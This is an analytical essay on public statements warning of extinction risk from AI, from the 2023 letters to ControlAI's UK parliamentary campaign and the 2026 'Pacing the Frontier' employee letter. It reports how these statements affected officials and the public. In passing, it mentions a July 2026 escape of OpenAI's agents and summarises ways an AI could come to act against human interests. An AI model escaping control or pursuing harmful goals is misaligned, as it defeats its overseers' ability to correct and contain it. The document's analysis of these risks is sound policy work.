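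That description does not fit the three chief executives very well. Two weeks before the statement, Altman had told a Senate subcommittee that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong". A week later, he and two OpenAI colleagues proposed an international agency for AI safety, modelled on the one for nuclear energy. Signing a statement that used the word "extinction" went further, but the executives had not been hiding all their concern. Hendrycks's remark may be truer of the less prominent signatories, though nobody has published a list of which of them had been silent before.

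### A diagnosis and two demands

The Future of Life Institute published the other two well-known texts. Its pause letter of March 2023 called on AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for six months. Its Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 called for a prohibition. The three texts differ in what they ask and in which prominent people signed:

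| | Pause letter, March 2023 | Statement on AI Risk, May 2023 | Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | A six-month halt to the largest training runs | That the world treat extinction risk as a priority | A ban until there is scientific consensus and public support |
| Heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | None signed | All signed | None signed |
| Bengio | Signed | Signed | Signed |
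| Hinton | Did not sign | Signed | Signed |

Within days, the pause letter had the support of Elon Musk and more than 1,000 others, but no executives from the major AI companies, as the Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) noted. The letter accused those companies of being in an "out-of-control race", so an executive who signed it would have been criticising their own employer and promising to stop work. Executives could sign the one-sentence May statement without doing either.

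A demand can also put off people who think it is too weak. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who had warned about AI for two decades, refused to sign the pause letter because he thought it asked for far too little. In May he signed the same sentence as the three chief executives, as Fast Company's *What is the real point of all these letters warning about AI* pointed out. Yudkowsky wanted the world to shut down the most advanced AI development and the executives were running it, so all four could only have signed a text that proposed no policy.

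Only two months separated the first two letters, but a lot happened in that time, and the executives might have become more willing to speak. The 2025 statement is some evidence against that explanation. If they had been growing steadily bolder, they might have signed it too, but they did not, although Hinton and Bengio did. The 2025 signatories also included people from outside the field, such as the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the political strategist Steve Bannon and Prince Harry.

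In these three cases, the diagnosis attracted the heads of companies and the two demands did not. Three letters are a small sample, and they differed in other ways. A ban is a much larger request than a six-month pause, and the Future of Life Institute organised both demands while a different group organised the diagnosis. Demands also do not put off everyone inside the companies, since employees of several of them signed one in July 2026. A better comparison would offer the same executives a diagnosis and a demand on the same day.

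### What officials said before and after

Two White House press briefings, exactly two months apart, are the closest thing to a before-and-after test. On 30 March 2023, Peter Doocy of Fox News asked the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, whether the government would regulate AI as the pause letter proposed. She replied seriously, citing the administration's existing work. Doocy then quoted Yudkowsky's prediction that without an indefinite pause "literally everyone on Earth will die", and asked if she agreed that this did not sound good. The White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023) records laughter in the room and from Jean-Pierre, who remarked on his delivery. When he asked whether the prediction was crazy, she said there was "a comprehensive process in place".

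On 30 May, Doocy asked whether President Biden agreed with the experts that AI posed an extinction risk comparable to nuclear war. This time Jean-Pierre called AI one of the most powerful technologies of the day and said that its risks had to be reduced and that companies must make sure their products are safe before release. She neither accepted nor rejected the claim about extinction. *AI 14 A Very Good Sentence*, a commentary from the same week, reported as good news that "no one laughed". The White House transcript supports this, because it marks laughter at several other points in the briefing but not during this exchange.

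The tone changed slightly, and some of the difference may be due to Doocy, who phrased his March question almost as a joke but not his May question. Jean-Pierre's answers barely changed in substance, since both times she pointed to what the administration was already doing. She also described the new letter as coming "from Elon Musk and CEOs". Musk had signed the March letter, but the center's press release does not list him among the notable signatories in May, so she had probably confused the two. If the White House press secretary was unsure that day who had signed, the list was not yet common knowledge among the people it was meant for.

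In London, the change began six days before the Center for AI Safety published its statement. On 24 May, Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, met the same three chief executives. The UK Government's official announcement, *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), reported that they had discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats".

Sunak reposted the statement and wrote that the government was "looking very carefully at this". He told broadcasters that he wanted people worried by the reports to be reassured, according to STV News' *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI*. Policy moved more slowly, and on 31 May Hayward (2023), in *Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI*, still described the government as "keenly light touch". A few days later, Sunak's adviser Matt Clifford said that within two years AI could be behind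 advances that "kill many humans" (The Irish Times, *Sunak's AI adviser warns tech could help produce killer weapons*, 2023).

The best evidence that the statement itself had an effect comes from the autumn, when two leaders quoted it. On 13 September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, cited the warning in her annual address. She also proposed a global panel on AI like the one that assesses climate science, according to the Italian news agency ANSA (2023). On 26 October, Sunak (2023) read out the whole statement in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*. He said that people need not lose sleep over the risk and that some experts thought it would never happen. But since so many of the biggest developers were warning of it, he said, "leaders have a responsibility to take them seriously, and to act".

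Sunak could not have made his argument in the same form if only professors had signed. He had met the three chief executives in May, so he probably learned little about their views from their signatures. But the signatures were a public fact that he could point to in front of an audience, and that no critic could dismiss as a private eccentricity. Common knowledge should help a politician in this way, though a speechwriter looking for a good quotation would have written the same speech.

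The policies Sunak announced were modest. He created an institute to test AI systems and proposed an international panel of experts, but said that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate". The speech shows that government testing of AI for extreme risks was within the Overton window, but not that a pause was, let alone a ban.

### Other possible causes

Four other events could have changed how officials talked:

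| Event | What it could account for | What it accounts for less well |
|---|---|---|
| Release of ChatGPT, November 2022 | More news about AI, and more warnings in it | Why the White House laughed in March but not in May |
| Release of GPT-4, March 2023 | Alarm at the speed of progress | The same, since the laughter came two weeks after the release |
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Reporters asking officials about AI risk | The same, since the laughter came while the letter was in the news |
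| Hinton's departure from Google, May 2023 | Officials taking existential risk more seriously by 24 May | The words that von der Leyen and Sunak used in the autumn |

Timing alone cannot rule out any of these, because officials may need weeks to absorb an event. Hinton's departure is a particularly serious rival explanation. He had no product to advertise, he had given up a job to speak, and his warnings were in the news for most of May. The White House had also called in the heads of the leading companies on 4 May, when Vice President Kamala Harris told them that they had a moral and legal duty to make their products safe, according to PBS's *Watch live White House holds news briefing*. By 30 May, Jean-Pierre had a well-rehearsed answer for any question about AI.

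News coverage suggests that ChatGPT was the main cause of the general rise in concern. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) found that the share of articles about AI containing language associated with danger rose from 37.7% before ChatGPT's release to 44.8% after it, and that language of warning became up to three times as common. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) found that the number of Swedish articles about AI rose sharply from January 2023, four months before the statement. Articles about short-term risks increased most, and those about long-term risks increased only modestly.

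These counts compare the periods before and after ChatGPT, so they can't isolate any effect of the statement. Nobody appears to have published a count of how often members of parliament or Congress mentioned extinction from AI in the weeks before and after 30 May. Such a count would take little work, because the official records of debates are public. If mentions of extinction rose sharply in June as a share of all mentions of AI, and stayed high, that would favour the statement over ChatGPT as the explanation. A rise that began in early May would point to Hinton instead.

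The statement probably made it easier for some leaders to use the word "extinction" in public, and it gave two of them a sentence to quote. But concern in government was already growing, and Sunak might well have founded the same institute without the statement.

### Little sign of an effect on the public

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, found "little strong evidence" that prominent warnings had increased public interest in regulating AI. They considered the 2023 statement the most successful of these warnings at attracting attention, yet online searches for "AI extinction" remained very low. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. In polls, the share of people concerned about losing control of AI held steady at around 60%.

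Trippenbach and colleagues also tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and existential risk came last in every demographic group. They suggest this is because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to engage with a danger unlike anything they have experienced. They think that AI poses an existential risk and want the public to demand action on it, so they had no obvious motive to find that warnings about it fail.

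Searches are a crude measure, though, because someone who has just read about the statement on a front page may see no need to look it up. Some search tools also scale their figures to the highest peak, so the August 2025 surge could make smaller, earlier rises look flat. And the message test shows how people react to campaign material, not to learning that the head of OpenAI has signed a warning.

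According to Axios, millions of people discovered in September 2026 how worried leading researchers were, more than three years after many of those researchers had signed the statement. This is better evidence of how little the public took in, and it shows that the front-page coverage of May 2023 did not make researchers' worry common knowledge among the general public.

They could still have done so among officials, a far smaller group whose staff follow such news as part of their job. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) reported that the statement appeared on the day of a meeting in Sweden where American and European officials were due to discuss regulating AI. Legislators and advisers also talk to each other, so they would soon learn who else had seen it. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research showing that when the public pays little attention to an issue, elites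 and institutions largely decide the outcome. In that case, reaching a few hundred influential people could matter more than reaching millions who soon forgot the statement.

The same research suggests that such an effect would be fragile. A politician who takes up extinction risk because other politicians have loses few votes by dropping it when the others lose interest or the industry lobbies against it. Trippenbach and colleagues expect policy in the United States to favour faster AI development unless the public mobilises.

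The public also had little hidden worry for the statement to reveal. The center's press release cited an earlier poll in which 61% of Americans said that AI threatens humanity's future. But voters lacked a reason to put AI ahead of unemployment or war when deciding how to vote, and a list of names does not provide one.

### Advertising, distraction and vagueness

Some critics thought the executives were advertising the power of their products. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, told Popular Science that the statement was "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm". Others suspected regulatory capture, in which large companies help write rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. The technology writer Alex Kantrowitz said on Twitter that the center's funding was opaque, and speculated that the publicity about AI's dangers might be linked to executives'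 calls for regulation. The Los Angeles Times, which reported the remark, added that social media companies such as Facebook had earlier asked for regulation and then had a say when lawmakers wrote it.

Altman's conduct gave the critics some support. He favoured government licences for the makers of large models, but had recently threatened to pull OpenAI out of Europe over the European Union's planned AI law, though he partly retracted the threat. This suggests he wanted regulation on his own terms. But neither theory explains why Hinton, Bengio and several hundred academics signed, as most of them had nothing to sell. Meta's absence also counts against the advertising theory, because Meta had powerful AI to advertise too. It fits the capture theory better, since Meta preferred to release its models openly and strict licensing could have made that difficult.

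Goudarzi (2023), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, asked why companies would keep improving a technology they feared so much. They may be hypocritical, or they may be racing their rivals, so a sincerely frightened executive may behave the same way as an insincere one. An executive's signature is therefore weak evidence of private belief. Hinton's signature is stronger evidence, because he gave up his job to speak freely.

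The complaint about distraction came mainly from people who study the harm AI already does. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, compared the signatories to cartoon villains who shout about a monster to draw attention away from data theft, pollution and bias. In the press release issued with the statement, the center had already called it "crucial" to address present harms, and Hendrycks told reporters that regulators could address both those harms and the risk of extinction.

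The evidence so far mostly supports Hendrycks. Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023, covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. Soon afterwards, ten American philanthropies pledged more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) found existential risk in only 6.7% of the North American articles it analysed and 9.0% of the European ones, while societal risks appeared in about half of the North American articles. The critics' best example is the summit that Sunak hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Three of its four round tables on risk dealt with subjects related to extinction, and only one with democracy, civil rights and fairness, but the hosts argued that other international forums were already dealing with present harms.

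The objection about vagueness is harder to answer. As DW observed, the sentence does not specify what the risks are, how severe they are, what would reduce them or who should act. *Existential Risk?*, a letter published in a newsletter a week later, expressed respect for Hinton and Bengio but questioned how AI could pose "any meaningful risk for our extinction". The interviewer in Merion West's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab* put a similar point to Krueger, arguing that people who want to restrict basic freedoms have to show how the disaster would happen.

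Shortly before publishing the statement, the center summarised Bengio's account of four ways an AI system might come to act against human interests. A malicious person might instruct it to do harm, its designers might specify its goal badly, it might adopt harmful subgoals in pursuit of a harmless goal, or competition might favour systems that behave selfishly. The summary covers how an AI system could become hostile, but not how it would then kill everyone.

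Philosophers disagree about how well others have filled that gap. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) challenges recent versions of the argument that advanced AI would seek power over people, and argues that governments' unprecedented concern calls for "a correspondingly strong argument". But *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) found hardly any scholarly work that rigorously set out the sceptical case either.

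The statement had to be vague for so many people to sign it, and this left readers unsure what the signatories had agreed to. The security expert Bruce Schneier signed it, but two days after its publication, Schneier (2023) wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he did not think AI would cause human extinction. He had understood the sentence to mean that AI deserves serious attention, as pandemics and nuclear war do, and the headlines surprised him. "I should also learn not to sign on to group statements," he added. Nobody knows how many other signatories read the sentence as he did.

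## Legislators asked to sign a statement on extinction risk

From late 2024, staff at ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, briefed members of both Houses of the UK Parliament and of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures one at a time, and asked them to sign a text that quotes the 2023 sentence. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez describes the objective as "to build common knowledge" of extinction risk and to encourage legislators to take a public stance. García Martínez leads the briefings, so most of what outsiders know about them comes from the campaign itself.

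### From a cold email to a signature

The staff write to legislators they have never met, and keep writing if they get no answer. Usually two of them then brief the legislator for about 45 minutes, show the list of people who signed the 2023 statement, and ask for a signature. They hope the signatory will go on to speak in public, in a debate or a newspaper, and finally take parliamentary action, such as tabling an amendment. García Martínez, in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, adds that the staff try to end each meeting by asking which colleague might also be interested.

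According to the first of the statement's three paragraphs, "Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists, and CEOs of leading AI companies" hold that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". In the second, signatories agree that specialised AIs, such as those used in science and medicine, "boost growth, innovation, and public services", but that "superintelligent AI systems would compromise national and global security". In the third, they say the UK can have the benefits and reduce the risks by "delivering on its promise to introduce binding regulation" for "the most powerful AI systems".

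The statement commits a signatory to less than it seems to. Its first paragraph accurately reports what other people have stated, and no part of it has legislators say in their own voice that AI could cause extinction. The Labour government made the promise in the third paragraph, so a Labour member who signs is asking ministers to keep their word, and an opposition member who signs is pointing out that they haven't.

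Even so, the word "extinction" seemed likely to discourage legislators from signing. When ControlAI showed the text to several MPs and parliamentary staffers, they all predicted that "nobody will add their name" to it.

### How many signed

| Date | Meetings | Signatories | Share of those briefed who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-May 2025 | Over 70 parliamentarians briefed | – | About 1 in 3 |
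| February 2026 | 140 first briefings | Over 100 | – |
| 5 May 2026 | Over 160 meetings | 125 | About 48.5% |
| 30 July 2026 | – | "More than 125" | – |

The May 2026 figures come from a forum post by lgonza and a co-author. Of the 125 signatories, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the devolved legislatures. The 48.5% signing rate covers only politicians who did not already support the campaign when their meeting began. At that rate, 160 meetings with one new politician each would produce about 78 signatures, which would leave 47 people who signed without a briefing or before it started. Emails from constituents account for only five to ten signatures. The people who signed unbriefed would be the best to interview about hidden worry, because they signed before any briefer could persuade them.

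García Martínez describes a pattern much like Kuran's model. The first ten signatures were the hardest to get, partly because early supporters saw more risk in taking a stance. The total then grew steadily to 40 or 50. After that, each new signature took less effort because supporters introduced their colleagues, and MPs saw people they trusted on the list. The share of briefed politicians who signed also rose, which fits this account. If the two percentages cover about 70 and 160 politicians, roughly 60% of those briefed after May 2025 signed. But other changes may also have raised the share: the briefers had improved their pitch, introductions probably led them to sympathetic people, and AI was in the news more.

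The campaign gained signatures more slowly after its first year, so the published totals do not show a bandwagon that kept accelerating. It passed 100 names around December 2025, about a year after it began systematic briefings, and reached 125 five months later, so the average fell from about eight signatures a month to five. In late July, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) still gave the total as more than 125. The staff may have turned to other work or been running out of legislators who were easy to persuade.

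lgonza and the co-author compared the campaign with eight others in Britain and placed its recruitment speed "at or near the top". They belong to a group that some ControlAI staff founded, which they disclose, and ControlAI commented on their draft. Their ranking also depends on counting peers and devolved members. Among MPs alone, their figures give a different order:

| Campaign | MPs who signed | Time | MPs per year |
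|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | About 46 | 16 months | About 35 |
| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill | 192 | 5.5 years | About 35 |
| People's Pledge, for a referendum on the EU | 87 | 12 months | 87 |
| The Big Ask, for a climate change law | 412 | 3.5 years | About 118 |

ControlAI's result is still impressive, because its roughly three staff started with no contacts in Parliament and were raising a subject that most legislators had never considered. The People's Pledge had a wealthy donor as its chairman, and 61% of the public already favoured a referendum. The Big Ask had the support of more than 100 organisations and about 200,000 letter-writers, and it only asked MPs to sign a parliamentary motion, which commits them to very little.

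### Did the briefings reveal worry or create it?

Preference falsification and knowledge falsification both require that a legislator already held the view before the briefing. Most of what the briefers report suggests that legislators did not. García Martínez estimated in 2025 that 80–85% of parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI, mainly from using ChatGPT for simple tasks. One staffer thought it was "only good for chicken recipes". One parliamentarian assumed that if a company were building something too dangerous, its board would stop it.

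These figures roughly limit how much hidden worry the first briefings could have uncovered. If one in three legislators signed and no more than one in five knew much about AI, then at least two-fifths of the signers knew little about it. Many of these people were probably hearing the argument for the first time, although someone can fear AI without knowing much about it.

Legislators welcomed a setting where they could ask "silly questions". This suggests they feared looking foolish for not understanding AI, rather than for being afraid of it. An American advocate quoted by García Martínez found similar gaps in knowledge in Washington, where one congressional district director asked for material explaining what a data centre is. Some legislators had a practical reason for silence. One interrupted a briefing to ask what a single politician could do about the problem, since otherwise "I can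 go home very aware and still not know what to do".

The failed prediction that nobody would sign is better evidence of a mistaken second-order belief, because MPs and their staff misjudged what their colleagues would sign. But they may have been right about what those colleagues thought at the time, and failed to foresee the effect of a briefing. The prediction was also right about most of the legislators in the first report, since about two-thirds of them did not sign.

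Two House of Lords debates in January 2026 show where some of the concern came from. According to Hansard (2026), the official record, Lord Fairfax, a Conservative, opened the first on 8 January and thanked ControlAI for help with his speech. He urged the government to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in Britain and seek an international ban. He had first raised his concerns in the House in his twenties, after reading a book on the subject, so although ControlAI gave him material and an occasion to speak, it did not cause his worry or free him to express it.

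Other speakers had learned from the campaign or from the experts it cites. Baroness Ritchie said she understood from "helpful briefings by ControlAI policy advisers" that no technical solution was in sight. Baroness Cass was openly persuaded by authority, reasoning that "if the AI executives are worried, I am worried".

Some speakers also showed signs of embarrassment. Lord Goldsmith insisted that the experts who had signed the open letters were not Luddites, and Baroness Browning said that it was not Luddite to share such concerns. Lord Hunt, who opened the second debate on 29 January, told the House "I am no Luddite" before he called for an international moratorium (Hansard, 2026). People rarely deny a charge that they don't expect, so the three may well have felt some of the social pressure that Kuran describes, though they spoke anyway.

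The second debate also shows that legislators can share a worry about AI without agreeing on a policy. Lord Markham accepted that a risk of about 10% was significant, but he feared a one-sided moratorium more, because North Korea or al-Qaeda might get to superintelligence first. Lord Tarassenko thought a moratorium would be unenforceable. Baroness Neville-Jones called one "highly desirable" but not possible in the short term. Ministers in both debates defended the existing policy of regulating most AI where people use it, and did not promise a new law.

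Confidential surveys before and after each briefing could show how much worry was hidden. The answer matters less for building common knowledge, because colleagues can learn who is worried from a public list whether the signers became worried recently or years ago. But if the briefings created the concern, the 140 conversations deserve more credit than the short signed statement.

### Private praise in Washington

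The clearest stories of politicians who worry in private come from the United States. *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (Soares, 2025) describes a dinner in late 2024 with an unnamed elected official. Nate Soares, who was then finishing *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about superintelligence, with Eliezer Yudkowsky, encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. Their boldest remark was that future AIs might help Iranians make nuclear material. The official replied, "My worries are much bigger than that", and talked about superintelligence wiping humanity out, perhaps starting within three years.

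The advocates at that table were the ones hiding their beliefs. They raised a smaller danger because they expected the official to find it more acceptable, and they guessed wrong. Soares thinks this habit is common among people who work on AI policy, and that it makes extinction look like a fringe concern. Connor Leahy and a co-author, Gabe, had attacked such strategic silence earlier.

Soares's other story is closer to preference falsification by politicians. Some members of Congress praised the book in private, but in June 2025 none of them was willing to endorse it publicly. There are innocent explanations, though. Praising an author's book to his face is polite and easy, and a politician may agree that the risk is serious without accepting that everyone will die. Soares reports that some people suspect officials of telling supporters what they want to hear, in which case their private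 praise would be insincere.

Soares says that most of the elected officials he approached about the book declined to comment, as did most people who work in AI. Of seven national security professionals, five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. He tried to keep a table of every approach but gave up when it "devolved into chaos", and he cannot share all the details of his dinners. He was also asking readers to preorder the book. If he remembers accurately, some politicians are more worried than they admit in public, but his stories give no idea of how many.

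Soares also returns in the post to a disagreement about SB 1047, a California bill that would, in his summary, have more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. The legislature weakened and passed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Soares had advised the drafters to be explicit about extinction and ask for much tougher rules. A friend among the drafters thought the veto proved that advice wrong, because a slightly milder bill might have become law. Soares drew the opposite conclusion, based on how Senator Ted Cruz and J. D. Vance talked about AI regulation. They treated it as a burden on an ordinary industry, and he thinks a bill requiring reports gave them no reason to see regulation as a response to a threat to everyone's life.

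Soares concedes that the outcome fits both views. A commenter on the post asked who would have switched to supporting a stronger bill, given that AI companies and investors had lobbied against the weak one. Soares replied that, as far as he recalled, he had expected an explicit bill to be less likely to pass but better for the public conversation, though this memory might be hindsight. The commenter also attributed the wider Overton window in Washington almost entirely to more capable AI. Soares answered that congressional staff had been receptive since the summer of 2023, and that blunt advocates deserve some of the credit. His friend was later surprised by the book's endorsements, which were "slightly breaking" their idea of what was politically acceptable, but still doubted that bluntness would have saved the bill.

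### From regulation to a ban

In Britain, ControlAI's supporters later made demands that go well beyond the statement. In March 2026, the Labour MP Alex Sobel and 11 co-sponsors from three parties tabled an amendment that would let ministers order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* defines superintelligence as AI that can, among other things, "autonomously compromise national security". Under that definition, the statement's warning that superintelligent AI would compromise national security is nearly true by definition, which makes the statement even easier to sign.

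On 8 September, Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence. *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* (Out-Law News) reports that ControlAI drafted it. Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill and seek an international agreement. They included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026).

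The earlier statement had 93 Westminster signatories. If mostly the same people signed the letter, about three-quarters of them moved from supporting regulation to supporting a ban. The heads of AI companies, by contrast, signed a statement about the risk in 2023 but none of the demands for action. However, the escape of OpenAI's agents in July gave legislators a reason to go further, whatever they had signed before.

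British politicians can now propose a ban on superintelligence and still be taken seriously. ControlAI's part in this is easier to trace than the 2023 statement's effect on Rishi Sunak, because the group helped to write a speech, an amendment and a bill. The government refused to support the bill, though *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) noted that it was "exploring" narrower measures. In October, the government was still struggling to agree on how far its rules should go, according to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026). On 19 November, the Plaid Cymru MP Ben Lake was due to lead what *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) called the first debate on the subject in the Commons chamber.

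Backbenchers can rarely pass a bill that ministers oppose. By lgonza and the co-author's count, ministers held at least 530 meetings about AI with the industry and its allies from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. Signatures that take little effort can still lead to a law. The Climate Change Bill appeared in the government's programme 18 months after the Big Ask began, although most of its supporters in Parliament had only signed a motion.

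Signatures do not show how a legislator will vote, particularly against party orders. In October 2011, 81 Conservative MPs defied their party to vote for a referendum on the EU. If Labour signatories defied theirs to vote for Sobel's bill, they would show that they were concerned enough about superintelligence to accept some damage to their careers.

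## Company employees and executives speaking out in 2026

On 28 July 2026, more than a thousand employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and several smaller AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Unlike the British legislators who signed ControlAI's statement, they had jobs at AI companies to lose. Their only request was that the US government back international work on technology and rules that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". "Frontier" is the industry's term for the most capable AI systems. Automated AI development, also called recursive self-improvement, means using AI to design and train its own successors.

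Before making its request, the statement warns of "a real risk" that AI's capabilities will outrun people's ability to understand or control them, and notes that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. The first listed signatory is John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines. He signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms".

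Jeff Klingner, a software engineer at Google, wrote that coordination becomes possible once people in China, the United States and the various companies see that all the others also think AI has to slow down. But the statement shows only that its signers want to be able to slow AI down, not that they want to do so now.

### Who signed

akrolsmir (2026), in a copy of *Pacing the Frontier* saved on launch day, counted 1,134 signers, of whom 867 gave their names and 267 were anonymous. A day later there were more than 1,200. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces an estimate by Andrew Trask of how much of each workforce had signed by that first evening. Trask took the numbers of employees from LinkedIn:

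| Company | Signers at launch | Anonymous signers (approximate) | Estimated share of workforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 1 in 4 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 1 in 6 | 3.3% |
| Google | 191 | 1 in 3 | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | 1 in 6 | – |

The combined share for the first three companies was about 4%. The Google figure is probably too high. Trask assumed a workforce of about 10,000, which appears to be the size of Google DeepMind, the company's AI division, but some signers work elsewhere in Google.

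The other 96% did not necessarily disagree. Many may not have heard of the statement before it came out, and these companies also employ lawyers and salespeople with no particular view on it. Senior researchers signed at a much higher rate. The list includes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon. Of the three chief executives who had signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, only Anthropic's Dario Amodei was on the launch list.

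### Signatures without names

Nearly a quarter of the signers signed the request anonymously, presumably because they saw some risk in being identified. The list doesn't show whom they feared. It may have been a manager, a future employer, an immigration officer or strangers online.

Fear of the employer does not fully explain why the share of anonymous signers varied between companies. Anthropic endorsed the statement and its chief executive signed it, yet about a quarter of the company's signers were anonymous. The share was smaller at Meta, even though its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained on the day of publication that rival companies' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. About fifty Meta employees had put their names to a text that clashed with his message. The share was highest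 at Google, which did not endorse the statement, so the employer's position may still have mattered to some people there.

In one respect, an anonymous signature is better evidence of belief than a named one. An ambitious Anthropic employee might sign by name to please management, but nobody gets credit for signing anonymously. The roughly 130 anonymous signatures from Anthropic are therefore hard to attribute to conformity.

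Seventy signers left public comments, and the boldest came from people who gave their names. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell of Anthropic called it "insane and suicidal" to build things smarter than humans without knowing how to control them. Swante Scholz of Google worried that the company was contributing to a race that made catastrophe more likely. None of the five anonymous comments criticises the writer's own employer. People who comment are likely to be the least afraid, but by July 2026 at least some employees could voice grave worries about AI under their own names.

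One anonymous commenter, from Anthropic, had found that many politicians still thought AI's capabilities "might be marketing" and did not realise that people inside the companies were debating whether AI would advance itself beyond their control "in two years or four". This fits the survey evidence that outsiders had the most to learn about researchers' views.

### "Pace" and not "pause"

The wording allowed people with very different views to sign. Signatories asked for preparation, so someone who thinks it is too early to slow down could still support the request. The organisers also wrote "pace" where earlier campaigners had written "pause", and left out the word "extinction", which was central to the 2023 statement.

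Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, used a car to explain the difference between pausing and pacing. Pausing means stepping on the brakes. Pacing means not attaching a rocket engine that would take the car from 65 to 10,000 miles an hour, unless someone can turn it off. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, said that he and most of the signers he knows have in mind a temporary slowdown, to a rate still much faster than today's. Mowshowitz quotes both in a later post, *The Pacing of the Frontier*. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signers, told Nolan (2026) that "they don't want a pause", in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

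Mowshowitz would have been more explicit about the danger, but he defends the compromise because he thinks the statement says about as much as it could while still attracting so many prominent signatories. He argues that without advance preparation, governments will either fail to coordinate when they need to or have to use much worse methods.

Nate Soares went through the statement clause by clause and found it "decent by the standards of 2024" but still too soft. It begins by saying that a dramatically better future "is not guaranteed". Soares objects that experts disagree about whether AI's chance of destroying civilisation is 2–20% or above 90%, and that a bridge would close at once if its engineers disagreed in this way. He also thinks "emerging risks" is ambiguous, because readers will think of AI agents that break into other companies' computers, while some signers mean machines that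 replace humanity. He would have written that society may need the option "to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". Mowshowitz also prefers that sentence, but thinks "stop" would have lost the statement a lot of signatures. He agrees that the ambiguity was deliberate.

Soares is right that some signers hold stronger views than the text expresses. Drake Thomas of Anthropic, who was delighted to sign, puts the chance of an outcome about as bad as extinction, or worse, at roughly 40%, which readers could not infer from the phrase "not guaranteed". Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might soon "urgently want" a coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban. Other signers were less worried. Jeremy Hadfield, also of Anthropic, does not believe the pace of development is dangerous yet, and Danny Sawyer of Google warned that a badly planned attempt to control it could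 do more harm than good. A stronger text would have represented Thomas and Carroll better, but Hadfield and Sawyer probably would not have signed it. The signers' comments partly make up for this by showing how much their views differ, but only a small minority wrote one.

In August, Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that leading technologists had called for "a pause button". This was a fair summary, except that the organisers had avoided the word "pause". He then demanded that the companies pause AI development immediately, which the signers had not requested. Mowshowitz could count Sanders's letter as a success for a mild text with impressive names, but some of Sanders's readers will now think that the signers want a pause.

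### Had the signers been hiding their views?

OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement. According to Axios, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters that his company had helped shape its language and that he had discussed the need to slow AI development with White House officials. Employees of the two companies supplied about three-quarters of the signatures, and they were agreeing with their management. This suggests they had not been concealing their worry from their employers, who would probably have been surprised or annoyed when it came out if they had.

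The view was also already public. On 4 June, Anthropic became the first leading AI company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, and disclosed at the same time that its model, Claude, was writing more than 80% of its code. Six days later, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Amodei wanted mandatory tests for several dangers, including loss of control. An Anthropic employee who signed in late July was therefore repeating what the company had been saying for nearly eight weeks.

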